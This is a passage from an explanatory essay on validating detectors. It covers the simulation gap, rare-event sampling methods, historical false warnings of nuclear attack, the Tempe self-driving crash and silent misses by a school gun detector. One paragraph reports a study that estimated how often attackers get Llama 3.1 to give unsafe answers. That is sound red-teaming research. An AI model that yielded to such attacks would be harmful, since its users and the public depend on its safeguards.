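*How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found a large gap between simulated and real data for cameras that record only changes in brightness. Detectors trained only on data from CARLA, a driving simulator, did poorly on real recordings, and their results improved almost linearly as the share of real data in the training set rose. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists possible causes of such gaps, including differences in the objects' appearance, the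 sensor and the background.

Synthetic images can still be useful for training. According to *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (2020), a survey of X-ray screening, studies have found that threat image projection improves detectors overall. But testers need real images to find out whether it has improved a particular detector.

Using several simulators helps filter out failures caused by the quirks of one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a true defect of a driving system only if it occurs in three simulators. This check doesn't help if all three leave out the same thing. For example, three simulators of a new foreign missile would probably rely on the same intelligence estimates.

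A missile-warning centre could also simulate a 300-missile attack by inserting recorded plumes from 30 real launches into recorded satellite images. The plumes and background would be real, but the simulation would contain only 30 different plumes and would not show what happens when plumes overlap, sensors overload or the enemy attacks the ground stations.

### Estimating a one-in-a-million miss rate

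Simulation removes the limit on the number of events, but each simulated event takes computing time. Suppose a detector misses a simulated launch with probability *p*. Plain sampling means simulating *N* launches as they would naturally occur and counting the misses. For small *p*, the standard error of the result, as a share of *p*, is about 1/√(*Np*). An error of ε therefore takes

*N* ≈ 1/(*p*ε²)

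launches. For a miss rate of one in a million and an error of 10 per cent, that is 100 million launches. At one second each, they would take a single computer more than three years.

Importance sampling makes misses more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for it. Suppose the detector misses a launch only if the exhaust is unusually faint and the cloud is unusually thick, and that each of these happens independently in one launch in 1,000. Engineers can set the simulator so that each happens in half of all launches. The detector then misses a quarter of them. To correct for this, the engineers give each simulated launch *x* a weight

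*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *P* is its natural probability and *q* its probability in the altered simulation. A launch with faint exhaust and thick cloud has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million. The estimated miss rate is the sum of the weights of all missed launches divided by the number of launches, which is about ¼ × 4 in a million, or one in a million. Since a quarter of the launches are misses, an error of 10 per cent takes only 300 launches.

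This works so well because the engineers knew what causes misses. Suppose the detector also misses one launch in a million because of a rare kind of glint, which the engineers left at its natural frequency. The true miss rate is then two in a million. But the glint has only a 0.03 per cent chance of appearing in 300 launches, so the engineers will almost certainly report a miss rate of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent.

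Subset simulation requires less knowledge of the causes. It needs only a measure of how close each launch came to being missed, such as the detector's own score. The engineers simulate a set of launches and keep the tenth with the lowest scores. They make small random changes to these launches, rejecting any that would raise the score above the cut-off, until they have a full set again. All of these launches now belong to the hardest tenth. They keep the lowest-scoring tenth of this set, and so on. If the cut-off reaches the detector's alarm threshold after six steps, the estimated miss rate is

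0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = one in a million

With *n* independent launches per step, each step adds 0.9/(0.1*n*) = 9/*n* to the squared relative error, so six steps add 54/*n*. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires 5,400 launches per step, or 32,400 in all. In practice, more launches are needed because the altered launches resemble the ones they came from. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,000 samples per step in its example, which would make 120,000 for six steps. That is enough for a 10 per cent error if the resemblance raises the variance by a factor of no more than 3.7.

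| Method | Simulated launches for an error of 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100,000,000 |
| Subset simulation, 20,000 per step | 120,000 |
| Subset simulation with independent launches | 32,400 |
| Importance sampling with known causes | 300 |

Subset simulation can also fail, because it relies on the network's scores falling gradually as conditions approach those that cause a miss. If the network misses a narrow group of launches but gives very similar ones high scores, the procedure may never reach that group.

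### What these methods have achieved

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used importance sampling to test a simulated self-driving car. The car shared a 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian motorway with five others, whose driving style the researchers had learned from videos of real traffic. Their program repeatedly shifted the other cars' positions, speeds and behaviour towards those that had led to near-collisions. By the end, the program tended to box the self-driving car in and made the cars behind it 20 per cent faster.

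A program that learned where to sample produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous situations as plain sampling. The number of runs needed for the same error may not fall by as much, because the situations have unequal weights. For a situation with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, 100,000 of the program's runs gave a standard error of 8.9 in a million, compared with 14.1 in a million for plain sampling. Plain sampling would have needed about 2.5 times as many runs to be equally precise. The program had also used 500,000 runs to learn where to sample, which is worthwhile only if engineers want a more precise estimate or can reuse what it learned.

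Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger savings. They trained a neural network to decide when another car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car under test. They removed uneventful moments from the training data, which were 99.8 per cent of all time steps in their basic experiment. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car under test crashed in about 1 in 6 million drives of 400 metres. With the trained network controlling the traffic, it crashed in about 1 in 310, and the researchers weighted each crash to correct for the increased rate.

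Feng and colleagues wanted a 90 per cent confidence interval extending no more than 30 per cent either side of the crash rate. Plain sampling required 190 million drives to reach this, while their method required 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. For comparison, they also tested a variant of the training, which underestimated the crash rate. They explain that a network trained only on situations it selects itself never finds the crashes it has missed.

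The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated traffic around it. They simplified the traffic model to make the tests practical. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million. But the car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so its cameras and laser scanners did not have to detect them. The experiment therefore shows how the car responds to dangerous traffic once it knows where the other vehicles are, but not whether it would have detected them.

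SCARCE adapts subset simulation to systems where nobody can write down a measure of how close an input is to failure. It learns that measure from labelled examples of failures and successes. Wang and colleagues first applied it to a network that reads handwritten digits, and estimated how often random changes to an image would make the network misread it. For comparison, they had tested a million changes per image and found an average rate of 4.03 in 1,000. Five versions of SCARCE gave between 4.02 and 4.03, while ordinary subset simulation gave 9.6. This is a good test of accuracy, but it doesn't show how well SCARCE handles much rarer failures, because plain sampling needs only about 25,000 runs to estimate a rate of 4 in 1,000 within 10 per cent.

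They then estimated how often users would get Llama 3.1, an open language model, to produce unsafe answers if between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 users were attackers. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 per cent on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28 per cent. The researchers had calculated these values by multiplying the success rate of attacks, 5 to 25 per cent, by the assumed share of attackers, so they did not observe rare successes among ordinary users. For another style of attack, the error was about 42 per cent, and it fell to 2.9 per cent after they recalibrated SCARCE with labelled examples of that style. This kind of recalibration is impossible for an event without real examples.

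SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee that, with 95 per cent confidence, its estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, which are the greater concern when estimating a miss rate.

### From the simulated miss rate to the real one

All of these methods estimate the miss rate in the simulator. Let *M* be the set of launches that the detector misses, *S*(*M*) their share of simulated launches and *R*(*M*) their share of real ones. The total variation distance *d* between simulated and real launches is the largest difference between their shares for any set of launches at all. *M* is one such set, so

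*R*(*M*) ≤ *S*(*M*) + *d*

If the simulated miss rate, *S*(*M*), is 0.1 per cent and *d* is 5 per cent, the real miss rate is at most 5.1 per cent. Importance sampling and subset simulation make the estimate of *S*(*M*) more precise, but they don't change *d*.

Measuring *d* takes real launches. Suppose 5 per cent of real launches are of a kind the simulator never produces, and the detector misses them all. A sample of 30 real launches has a 21 per cent chance of including none of these. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they make up less than 1 per cent of real launches, engineers would need a sample of 299, all of kinds the simulator produces. If the detector caught all 299, engineers could show with the same confidence that its miss rate is below 1 per cent, without using a simulator.

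The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If simulated images have a slightly different noise pattern from real ones, a statistician may be able to tell the two apart every time, which makes *d* 100 per cent even if the detector ignores the noise. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between a system's results in the two. A simulator can have a large reality gap and a small performance gap, so it doesn't have to copy reality exactly to be useful.

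Engineers could ignore the images and compare only the detector's scores on simulated and real launches. This is much easier, but it still takes many real launches. Suppose the scores of 30 real launches match the simulated ones perfectly. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the real miss rate could still be up to 22 percentage points higher than the simulated one, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This bound holds for every threshold at once. If engineers fix a single threshold in advance and the detector catches all 30 launches, the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5 per cent, and calculating it requires no simulator.

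### How large the gap is in practice

Researchers have measured the gap between simulated and real performance for systems that they can test cheaply in reality. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) reports tests of a small wheeled robot that a deep network steers by camera. The researchers tried to make the robot leave its track by adding patches of noise to the camera images. They ran 60 patterns of patches on the real robot and twice each in a simulator, giving 120 comparisons.

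| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The real robot failed in 95 per cent of the cases where the simulated robot failed, but also in 28 of the 59 cases (47 per cent) where the simulated robot completed its lap. The real track had tighter turns, which may explain part of the difference between the simulated and real results. Sohail and colleagues conclude that simulation is useful for finding failures but does not prove that a system is safe.

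The 95 per cent also depends on how common failures are. The researchers had designed the patterns to cause trouble, and the real robot failed in 72 per cent of the comparisons. If it had failed in only 1 per cent, about 7 per cent of simulated failures would have matched real ones at the same error rates.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a similar check on small drones. Of six faults found in simulation, four also occurred in field tests, which gives an exact 95 per cent interval of 22 to 96 per cent for the share that recur. The field tests started from failures seen in simulation, so they do not measure how many real failures the simulator missed. *SimFusion* (2026), which combines a simpler driving simulator with a more detailed one, treats failures that the simpler one misses as more serious than false failures, which waste effort, because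 missed failures stay in the system.

Such comparisons with reality are less common than the amount of research suggests. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) examined 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap for self-driving cars. Only 55 checked their results against a reference in which the road scene, sensing and vehicle control were all real, counting recorded data as real. Another 40 had no reference for any of the three.

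*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that engineers at several companies said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to simulate faithfully. One engineer added that a network may behave differently once converted to run on the vehicle's smaller computer. A missile detector running on a satellite could have the same problem, but engineers can find it by testing the converted version on the ground.

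### What simulation can still contribute

The bound treats the simulator as a black box, but engineers who build one from physics can check its parts separately. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the reality gap into four parts, each with its own remedy. In missile warning, two of these can be checked without an attack:

- The dynamics gap concerns how the missile flies and burns. Engineers can measure the exhaust of their own rockets on test stands and in flight.
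- The observation gap concerns what the sensor reports. Engineers can compare simulated images with real ones of test launches and forest fires.
- The distribution gap concerns which missiles an enemy would fire, how many and in what weather. Test launches don't show this.
- The objective gap arises when success in the simulator would not be success in reality, for example if it counts a detection that comes too late for anyone to act on.

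This is a good reason to trust a simulated launch of a familiar rocket more than the general bound would allow, but a weaker reason to trust a simulated attack, because the parts may interact. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that testing the parts of a driving system separately is not enough, since flaws often arise where they connect. Similarly, accurate models of one plume and of the sensor do not guarantee an accurate simulation of 300 plumes when the sensor is close to overload.

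Simulation is more useful for finding faults in a detector than for showing that it has none. If a detector misses a simulated launch that is physically possible, the detector has a weakness, however unlikely that launch is. To find such a weakness, engineers don't need to know *d* or how often such launches occur. They only need to check that one example is realistic, perhaps by staging something similar. O'Kelly and colleagues make this point about their own method, which can still find dangerous situations when the model of normal traffic is wrong.

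Good simulated results can also give an assessor some of the prior confidence that reduces the number of real launches needed. In the conservative Bayesian calculation described earlier, a prior confidence of 90 per cent cut that number from 59 to 19. To justify such confidence, the assessor would need a record of how well the simulator had predicted real results. Engineers could build one by using the simulator to predict the detector's score before each test launch, then comparing the prediction with the actual score. After a few years they would know how far to trust the simulator for single launches, but they could not build such a record for an attack by hundreds of missiles.

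## Cases that nobody foresaw

Simulators and test lists contain only the kinds of event that their designers thought to include. An input can be missing from the tests for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

An unforeseen case is a kind of input that nobody listed when the engineers designed and tested the detector, so collecting more examples of the listed kinds does nothing to reveal it. Some rare cases are foreseen, and engineers lack only examples of them. They know that volcanoes erupt, for instance, so they can look for recordings of eruptions and test a missile detector on them. Other inputs are unusual combinations of familiar conditions. If 20 conditions, such as high cloud or a low sun, can each be present or absent, they can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and nobody will test most of those.

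Real incidents don't always fit one of these descriptions neatly, as two false warnings of nuclear attack and a fatal car crash show.

### Moonrise at Thule, 1960

In November 1957, the US Air Force issued its requirement for a Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. The Air Force wanted 100 per cent reliability and radars that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command history. The planners therefore knew of some things that might fool the system, but Ray does not mention the moon as one of them.

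The first station, near Thule in Greenland, began limited operation on 1 October 1960. It had four fixed reflectors, each larger than a football field, which sent out radar pulses in two flat fans at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. When an object crossed the fans, a computer estimated its path and where it would land. The original plan also included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but budget cuts left Thule without one until 1961.

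On 5 October the moon rose into the lower fan and set off an alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The alarm was at level five, the highest at the time. The moon took another 20 minutes to reach the upper fan, which is very slow for a missile whose whole flight lasts 33 to 46 minutes.

The radar probably miscalculated the moon's distance. An echo from a missile 4,600 kilometres away, roughly the limit of the radar's range, returns in 0.03 seconds, but an echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out more pulses. If it matches the echo to the latest pulse, the moon appears to be within missile range.

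Engineers already knew that the moon reflects radar. A Pentagon assessment of missile defence, DDR&E (1961), recalls that they had considered a moon echo remarkable a few years earlier, but that stronger transmitters had since made such echoes numerous. The designers of the Thule station had all the relevant knowledge, but apparently nobody applied it to the warning computer. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes the moon echoes as a problem that no one had considered during the design.

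There is little doubt about the cause, but accounts differ on why NORAD dismissed the alarm. Ray says it was because the computer predicted no impacts, as do Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a television re-enactment, adds that the computers also showed no point of origin. According to Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, the decisive moment came when the Canadian officer in charge, Air Marshal Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York.

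The reports also disagree about the size of the threat. Time reports more than a hundred objects on the screens, while a press cutting, *4-Minute Nightmare*, reports a single missile. Wright found versions in which the staff calmly checked the system and others in which they came close to panic. Of the reasons given, the missing impact points are the best supported, because both official histories cite them. Slemon may well have asked about Khrushchev too, since the two reasons are compatible.

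Wright also reports that the warning gave the certainty of an attack as 99.9 per cent. Such a figure can account only for errors that the system's designers considered, so if they had not thought of moon echoes, their calculation treated the probability of those echoes as zero.

Engineers soon stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. According to Ray, the next ones came from electrical interference from vehicles near the reflectors and from signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers. Then satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms by crossing both fans. Only two satellites had reached orbit when the Air Force wrote its requirement in 1957. Engineers installed a fix for the satellite alarms in July 1961, nine months after the moonrise.

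### Five missiles from one base, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites. An alarm signalled a missile launch in the United States, and four more alarms followed. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

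The usual explanation comes from Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, who worked it out from the positions of the satellite and the sun:

- The satellite, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. It viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which the designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight.
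- A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana led almost exactly to the sun, an alignment that can occur near the autumn equinox.
- High clouds above the base could then have reflected sunlight towards the satellite like a mirror. There was little air above them to absorb it, so the infrared sensor received a bright signal resembling a rocket's exhaust.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess. As support, they note that a year later the Soviet Union apparently began using a geostationary satellite as a backup, to view the missile fields from two angles. But a second angle would also have been a sensible response to several other faults. By 2025, retellings such as Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* were presenting the guess as fact.

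According to a case study by Chatham House, a London think tank, Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with sunlight reflecting off clouds, because a mirror-like reflection goes in one direction and a satellite elsewhere should not have detected it. Either Petrov did not make the check as described, or the reflection is not the whole explanation. The Soviet records were secret, and the case study relies mainly on interviews that Petrov gave years later.

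According to Forden and colleagues, one reason for Petrov's decision was that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Chatham House lists several more. No radar or telescope had confirmed the launches, and an attack would not come from a single base. The computer also gave its warning the highest reliability rating, which Petrov found suspicious because he thought a rating that high was technically impossible. He had spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew that the satellites had been rushed into service. Even so, he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

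It is less clear how much depended on Petrov. Chatham House says he told his superiors that the alarm was false, while Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. The satellites may already have alerted the General Staff automatically. Chatham House believes that the Soviet Union planned to launch its missiles only once it was under attack, not on a warning alone.

If the explanation is right, an unusual combination of familiar conditions caused the 1983 alarm. The designers knew about sunlight and clouds, and had taken precautions against sunlight. Petrov didn't identify the clouds as the cause. He dismissed the alarm because it didn't match the attack he expected, and the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles.

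### A woman pushing a bicycle, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving software and installed it in a Volvo. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

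| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
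| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways across the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to generate a path, it predicted that she would travel along her lane.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay the company had introduced because it feared false alarms. By then, the software could not prevent a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

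The sensors detected her in time for the car to stop. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits.

People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so this event was foreseeable. According to NTSB's report, the software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, so the report's statement that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians is slightly too strong. The engineers seem to have allowed for the crossing but not for a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, but even that much driving can reveal little about a combination of events that did not occur during it.

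Volvo had already dealt with the problem. Its emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's software drove, could detect pedestrians and cyclists. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB names the human operator, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The crash therefore suggests that a team can overlook a case that another team has already solved. It is weaker evidence than the Thule alarm that surprises are unavoidable.

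### The argument from unforeseen cases

These incidents illustrate a general argument about test lists:

1. The world supplies kinds of input without a known limit.
2. Engineers draw up test lists from experience and imagination, which are both limited.
3. So some kinds of input remain untested.
4. A detector gets some of the untested kinds wrong, with consequences that matter.
5. So a detector that passes every test on the list may still fail badly in use.

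How varied a detector's inputs are depends on where it works. A camera that inspects one product under fixed lighting may receive only a few dozen kinds of input, and a careful engineer could list nearly all of them. A missile-warning satellite views a large part of the Earth, including its weather, industry and wars. An enemy may also design new inputs to fool it.

A list of test cases limited by experience and imagination could still happen to include every kind of event that occurs during the detector's working life, but for a satellite that would be remarkable luck.

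The claim that untested kinds of input cause serious errors needs evidence, because a detector may handle an unfamiliar input correctly. The Thule radar must have picked up many unlisted things without raising an alarm. The cases of the moon, the satellites and the clouds over Montana support the claim, but people remember them because they caused trouble, so they do not show what share of unlisted inputs a detector gets wrong.

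The argument is sound, but it establishes only a possibility. It also applies to smoke alarms, which people still use. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a detector needs to know how often new kinds of input occur and how much harm they would cause.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A method that Alan Turing devised during the Second World War, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next item will be of a kind not seen before. Suppose that the operators of a warning system have logged 200 anomalies and sorted them by cause, and that 40 of the anomalies have a cause that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of such single cases:

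40/200 = 20 per cent

The reason becomes clear if we remove one anomaly from the log and check whether its cause appears among the other 199. For the 40 single cases it does not, so each would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest. If the next anomaly comes from the same source as the others, the chance that it will be a surprise is about 40 in 200, or 20%. We can calculate this without knowing how many kinds of anomaly exist.

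If another 20 causes appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives the estimate an approximate 95 per cent interval of 12 to 28 per cent.

The method can fail completely when the log is short. Suppose a new radar has logged five false alarms, all caused by the moon. No cause appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. But even if other causes produced 45 per cent of false alarms, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all five came from the moon. If each of the five alarms had a different cause, the estimate would be 100 per cent, which is no more believable than zero.

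The method also assumes that future anomalies come from the same mix as past ones. A log from 1957 could not have shown how often satellites would cross the radar fans in 1961. An enemy who develops a decoy changes the mix on purpose, and so do engineers who repair a fault. If they eliminated every cause in the log of 200, anomalies should become about five times rarer, but all the remaining ones would have causes that aren't in the log.

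The estimate depends on what people count as a kind. Vehicles and signal generators both caused interference at Thule, so an analyst could record one kind of false alarm or two. Finer categories produce more categories with only one case, which raises the estimate. The estimate also combines all the unseen kinds, so analysts can't tell from it whether any of them would resemble a mass attack or make the detector miss one, and there is no log of actual mass attacks.

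### How engineers search for unknown hazards

Carmakers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise even though no part is broken, for example because a sensor misreads an unusual scene. The Tempe crash fits that description, since Uber's system recorded no sensor or system failure on the trip. The standard groups driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples below apply these groups to Uber's car before the crash.

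| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian uses a crosswalk and the car stops | Heavy snow, in which Uber did not allow tests |
| Unknown | An unfamiliar object stands beside the road and the car passes it safely | A pedestrian's classification keeps changing as she crosses |

Engineers can improve the system to handle a known unsafe scenario safely, or keep the system away from it, as Uber did with snow. They have to find an unknown unsafe scenario before they can do either. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not to find every unsafe scenario.

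One way to look for such cases is to go through the system step by step and ask what could disrupt each part. An engineer at Thule who asked what else in the sky reflects radio waves would probably have thought of the moon. This works best when done by people who did not design the system, because they are less likely to share the designers' assumptions.

Engineers can also test combinations of conditions systematically. Although 20 conditions combine in more than a million ways, eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of conditions in all four states (both present, both absent, or either one alone). But the explanation of the 1983 alarm requires at least three conditions at once: the satellite in a certain part of its orbit, the sun in line with it and the base, and high cloud above the base. Tests that cover every pair can miss that combination. Engineers can try many more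 combinations in simulation, provided that the simulator includes sunlight, clouds and their reflections.

The remaining approach is to run the system in the real world before anyone relies on it, and to record every surprise. The moon alarm was in effect such a discovery, since it came before Thule's operators declared the station ready for use, even in manual mode, on 31 December 1960. Moonrise is frequent, so a few weeks of trial operation would almost certainly have revealed the problem. But a midsummer trial would miss an alignment that occurs near the equinox.

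The zero-failure bound applies to such trials too. If 299 independent, representative days pass without a new unsafe scenario, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that one turns up on fewer than 1 day in 100. That may be enough for a test car with an attentive driver, but not for a system that could start a war. The count also leaves out new scenarios that nobody notices. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs could help find them, though it can fail too.

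### Broader training, human surprise and trial and error

A network pre-trained on a large share of what people have written and photographed should encounter fewer unfamiliar cases than one trained on a few thousand missile tracks. The general-purpose models of 2026 can explain that the moon reflects radar and that clouds reflect sunlight, and engineers could use them to extend a test list. The list would then not be limited to what one team has experienced or imagined, so this objection does weaken the argument.

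However, the relevant facts were available before all three incidents. Radar engineers had received echoes from the moon, the Soviet designers had considered sunlight, and everyone at Uber knew that people cross roads. The people building each system failed to work out what those facts meant for it. A broadly trained model might help them do that, but it could describe moon echoes correctly and still misread the radar data.

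People also don't always handle surprises well. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs a case in which operators had good evidence that an alarm was false. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. The satellites and radars showed no attack. Bomber crews were still told to start their engines, and more than half an hour passed before the alert ended.

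The main cause of the false alarm was a 47-cent computer chip that inserted the digit 2 at random into messages between command centres. Those messages constantly reported the number of incoming missiles so that operators could check the circuits, but they also created a new way for the system to fail. The error recurred three days later while technicians were trying to reproduce it, and the crews again started their engines. Podvig doubts that a checklist can cover every scenario, but also concludes that having people involved guarantees nothing.

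Unforeseen cases are therefore a problem for any warning system, whether people or networks interpret the data. A fair comparison would count how many of these cases each gets wrong, but too few incidents are well documented to do that. The incidents do show that people can sometimes use facts the detector lacks, such as Khrushchev's visit to New York.

Detectors also improve by trial and error, and the systems at Thule, Oko and Uber all became better at handling the kind of case they had gotten wrong. Engineers at Thule dealt with the moon, the interference and the satellites in turn. After 1983, Soviet and later Russian engineers changed Oko's hardware and software, and Forden and colleagues say they had more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena. Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes.

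But trial and error works only when people survive their errors and can learn from them, and a country that launches nuclear missiles because of a false alarm cannot correct the mistake afterwards. Trial and error can still reduce false alarms as long as somebody dismisses each one in time, although Wright warns that some surprises may be too rare to have happened yet. It helps much less with misses, because a detector would face its first real test only during an actual nuclear attack.

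## Failures that give no sign

A silent failure is an error that does not show in the detector's output or surroundings when it happens. People can notice and act on most other failures. If a missile-warning program crashes, the screen freezes and somebody restarts it. If it cannot classify a track because the data are corrupt, an analyst can look at the track, and a score of 0.5 shows that the classification is uncertain. But if the program gives a real launch a score of 0.01, the crew sees the same screen as when there is no launch.

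False alarms usually get noticed, because an alarm makes somebody check. In Baltimore County, safety staff canceled the alert about Taki Allen in about two minutes. But according to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring staff review only alerts that meet a set threshold, so they never see a gun that the software scores below that threshold.

### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old student, opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then shot himself. The two police officers assigned to the school were in another part of the building and reached the cafeteria just after he died, according to the city's police department, MNPD.

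Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that the district had used Omnilert's software in its schools since February 2024 and had spent about $1 million on it. The software raised no alarm for Henderson's gun.

The district and the company give different reasons. A day after the shooting, district spokesman Sean Braisted said Henderson had been too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive told CNN that the gun had not been visible to the cameras. In a later statement to WPLN News, a local broadcaster, the company added that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room.

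It is unclear from the public accounts whether the gun was in the picture but too small to recognise, or outside the picture altogether. In the first case, the software missed a positive. In the second, it had no positive to detect, and the fault lies in the choice of cameras. But a school buys such a system to learn that somebody has drawn a gun, and by that definition the system as a whole missed one in either case.

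Omnilert points out that the software later flagged guns drawn by police officers, including on the cafeteria camera. This is good evidence that the software was running, but only weak evidence that it could detect a student's pistol on the far side of a crowded room, because the officers may have been closer and easier to see.

This miss was obvious as soon as Henderson fired the gun. If he had taken it home without using it, the software's record would have looked the same as on a day with no gun. Two experts told Musa that there were no data on whether gun detectors prevent school shootings, because the technology was too new. The district has since put Omnilert's software on more cameras and added a second detection system in its middle and high schools. The wounded student's lawsuit is one of the first major legal tests of such detectors, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*.

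### Misses that never enter the record

An archive without the missed launches makes a detector look better than it is, as described earlier, and finding a few of the misses hardly helps. If a detector misses a share *m* of real events and people later discover a share *s* of those misses, the miss rate in the log is

*ms* / (1 − *m* + *ms*)

If the detector misses 20 of 100 launches and people later discover only two of those misses, the log contains 80 detections and two misses. The miss rate calculated from the log is then 2.4 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

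When a detector starts missing more events, the drop in its count can look like a drop in real events. If there are 65 real missile events a year on average, chance alone would put the number between about 49 and 81 in most years. A rise in the miss rate from zero to 10 per cent would lower the average logged count to 58.5, a change too small to stand out from this normal variation.

Operators can look for misses by checking a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm. In the year of missile tracks described earlier, 62,349 tracks stayed below the threshold, and one of them was a launch. Analysts would have to check about 59,000 tracks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If ten of the tracks were launches, they would have to check about 16,000 for the same chance of finding at least one. This method works only if analysts can recognise a launch that the detector missed.

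### Why a network's confidence is a poor warning

If networks were unsure whenever they were wrong, low confidence would reveal the misses. Many networks calculate one number for each possible answer and turn these numbers into scores with the softmax function. If *f*ₖ is the number for answer *k*, its score is

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σᵣ exp(*f*ᵣ)

where the sum runs over all the answers. The scores always add up to 1. A network with only the answers "launch" and "no launch" therefore has to divide its confidence between them, even if the input is meaningless noise. Only the difference between the numbers matters: 5 and 2 give scores of 95 and 5 per cent, and so do −100 and −103.

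*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a common type, become extremely confident on inputs far from their training data. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the outputs change linearly with the input.

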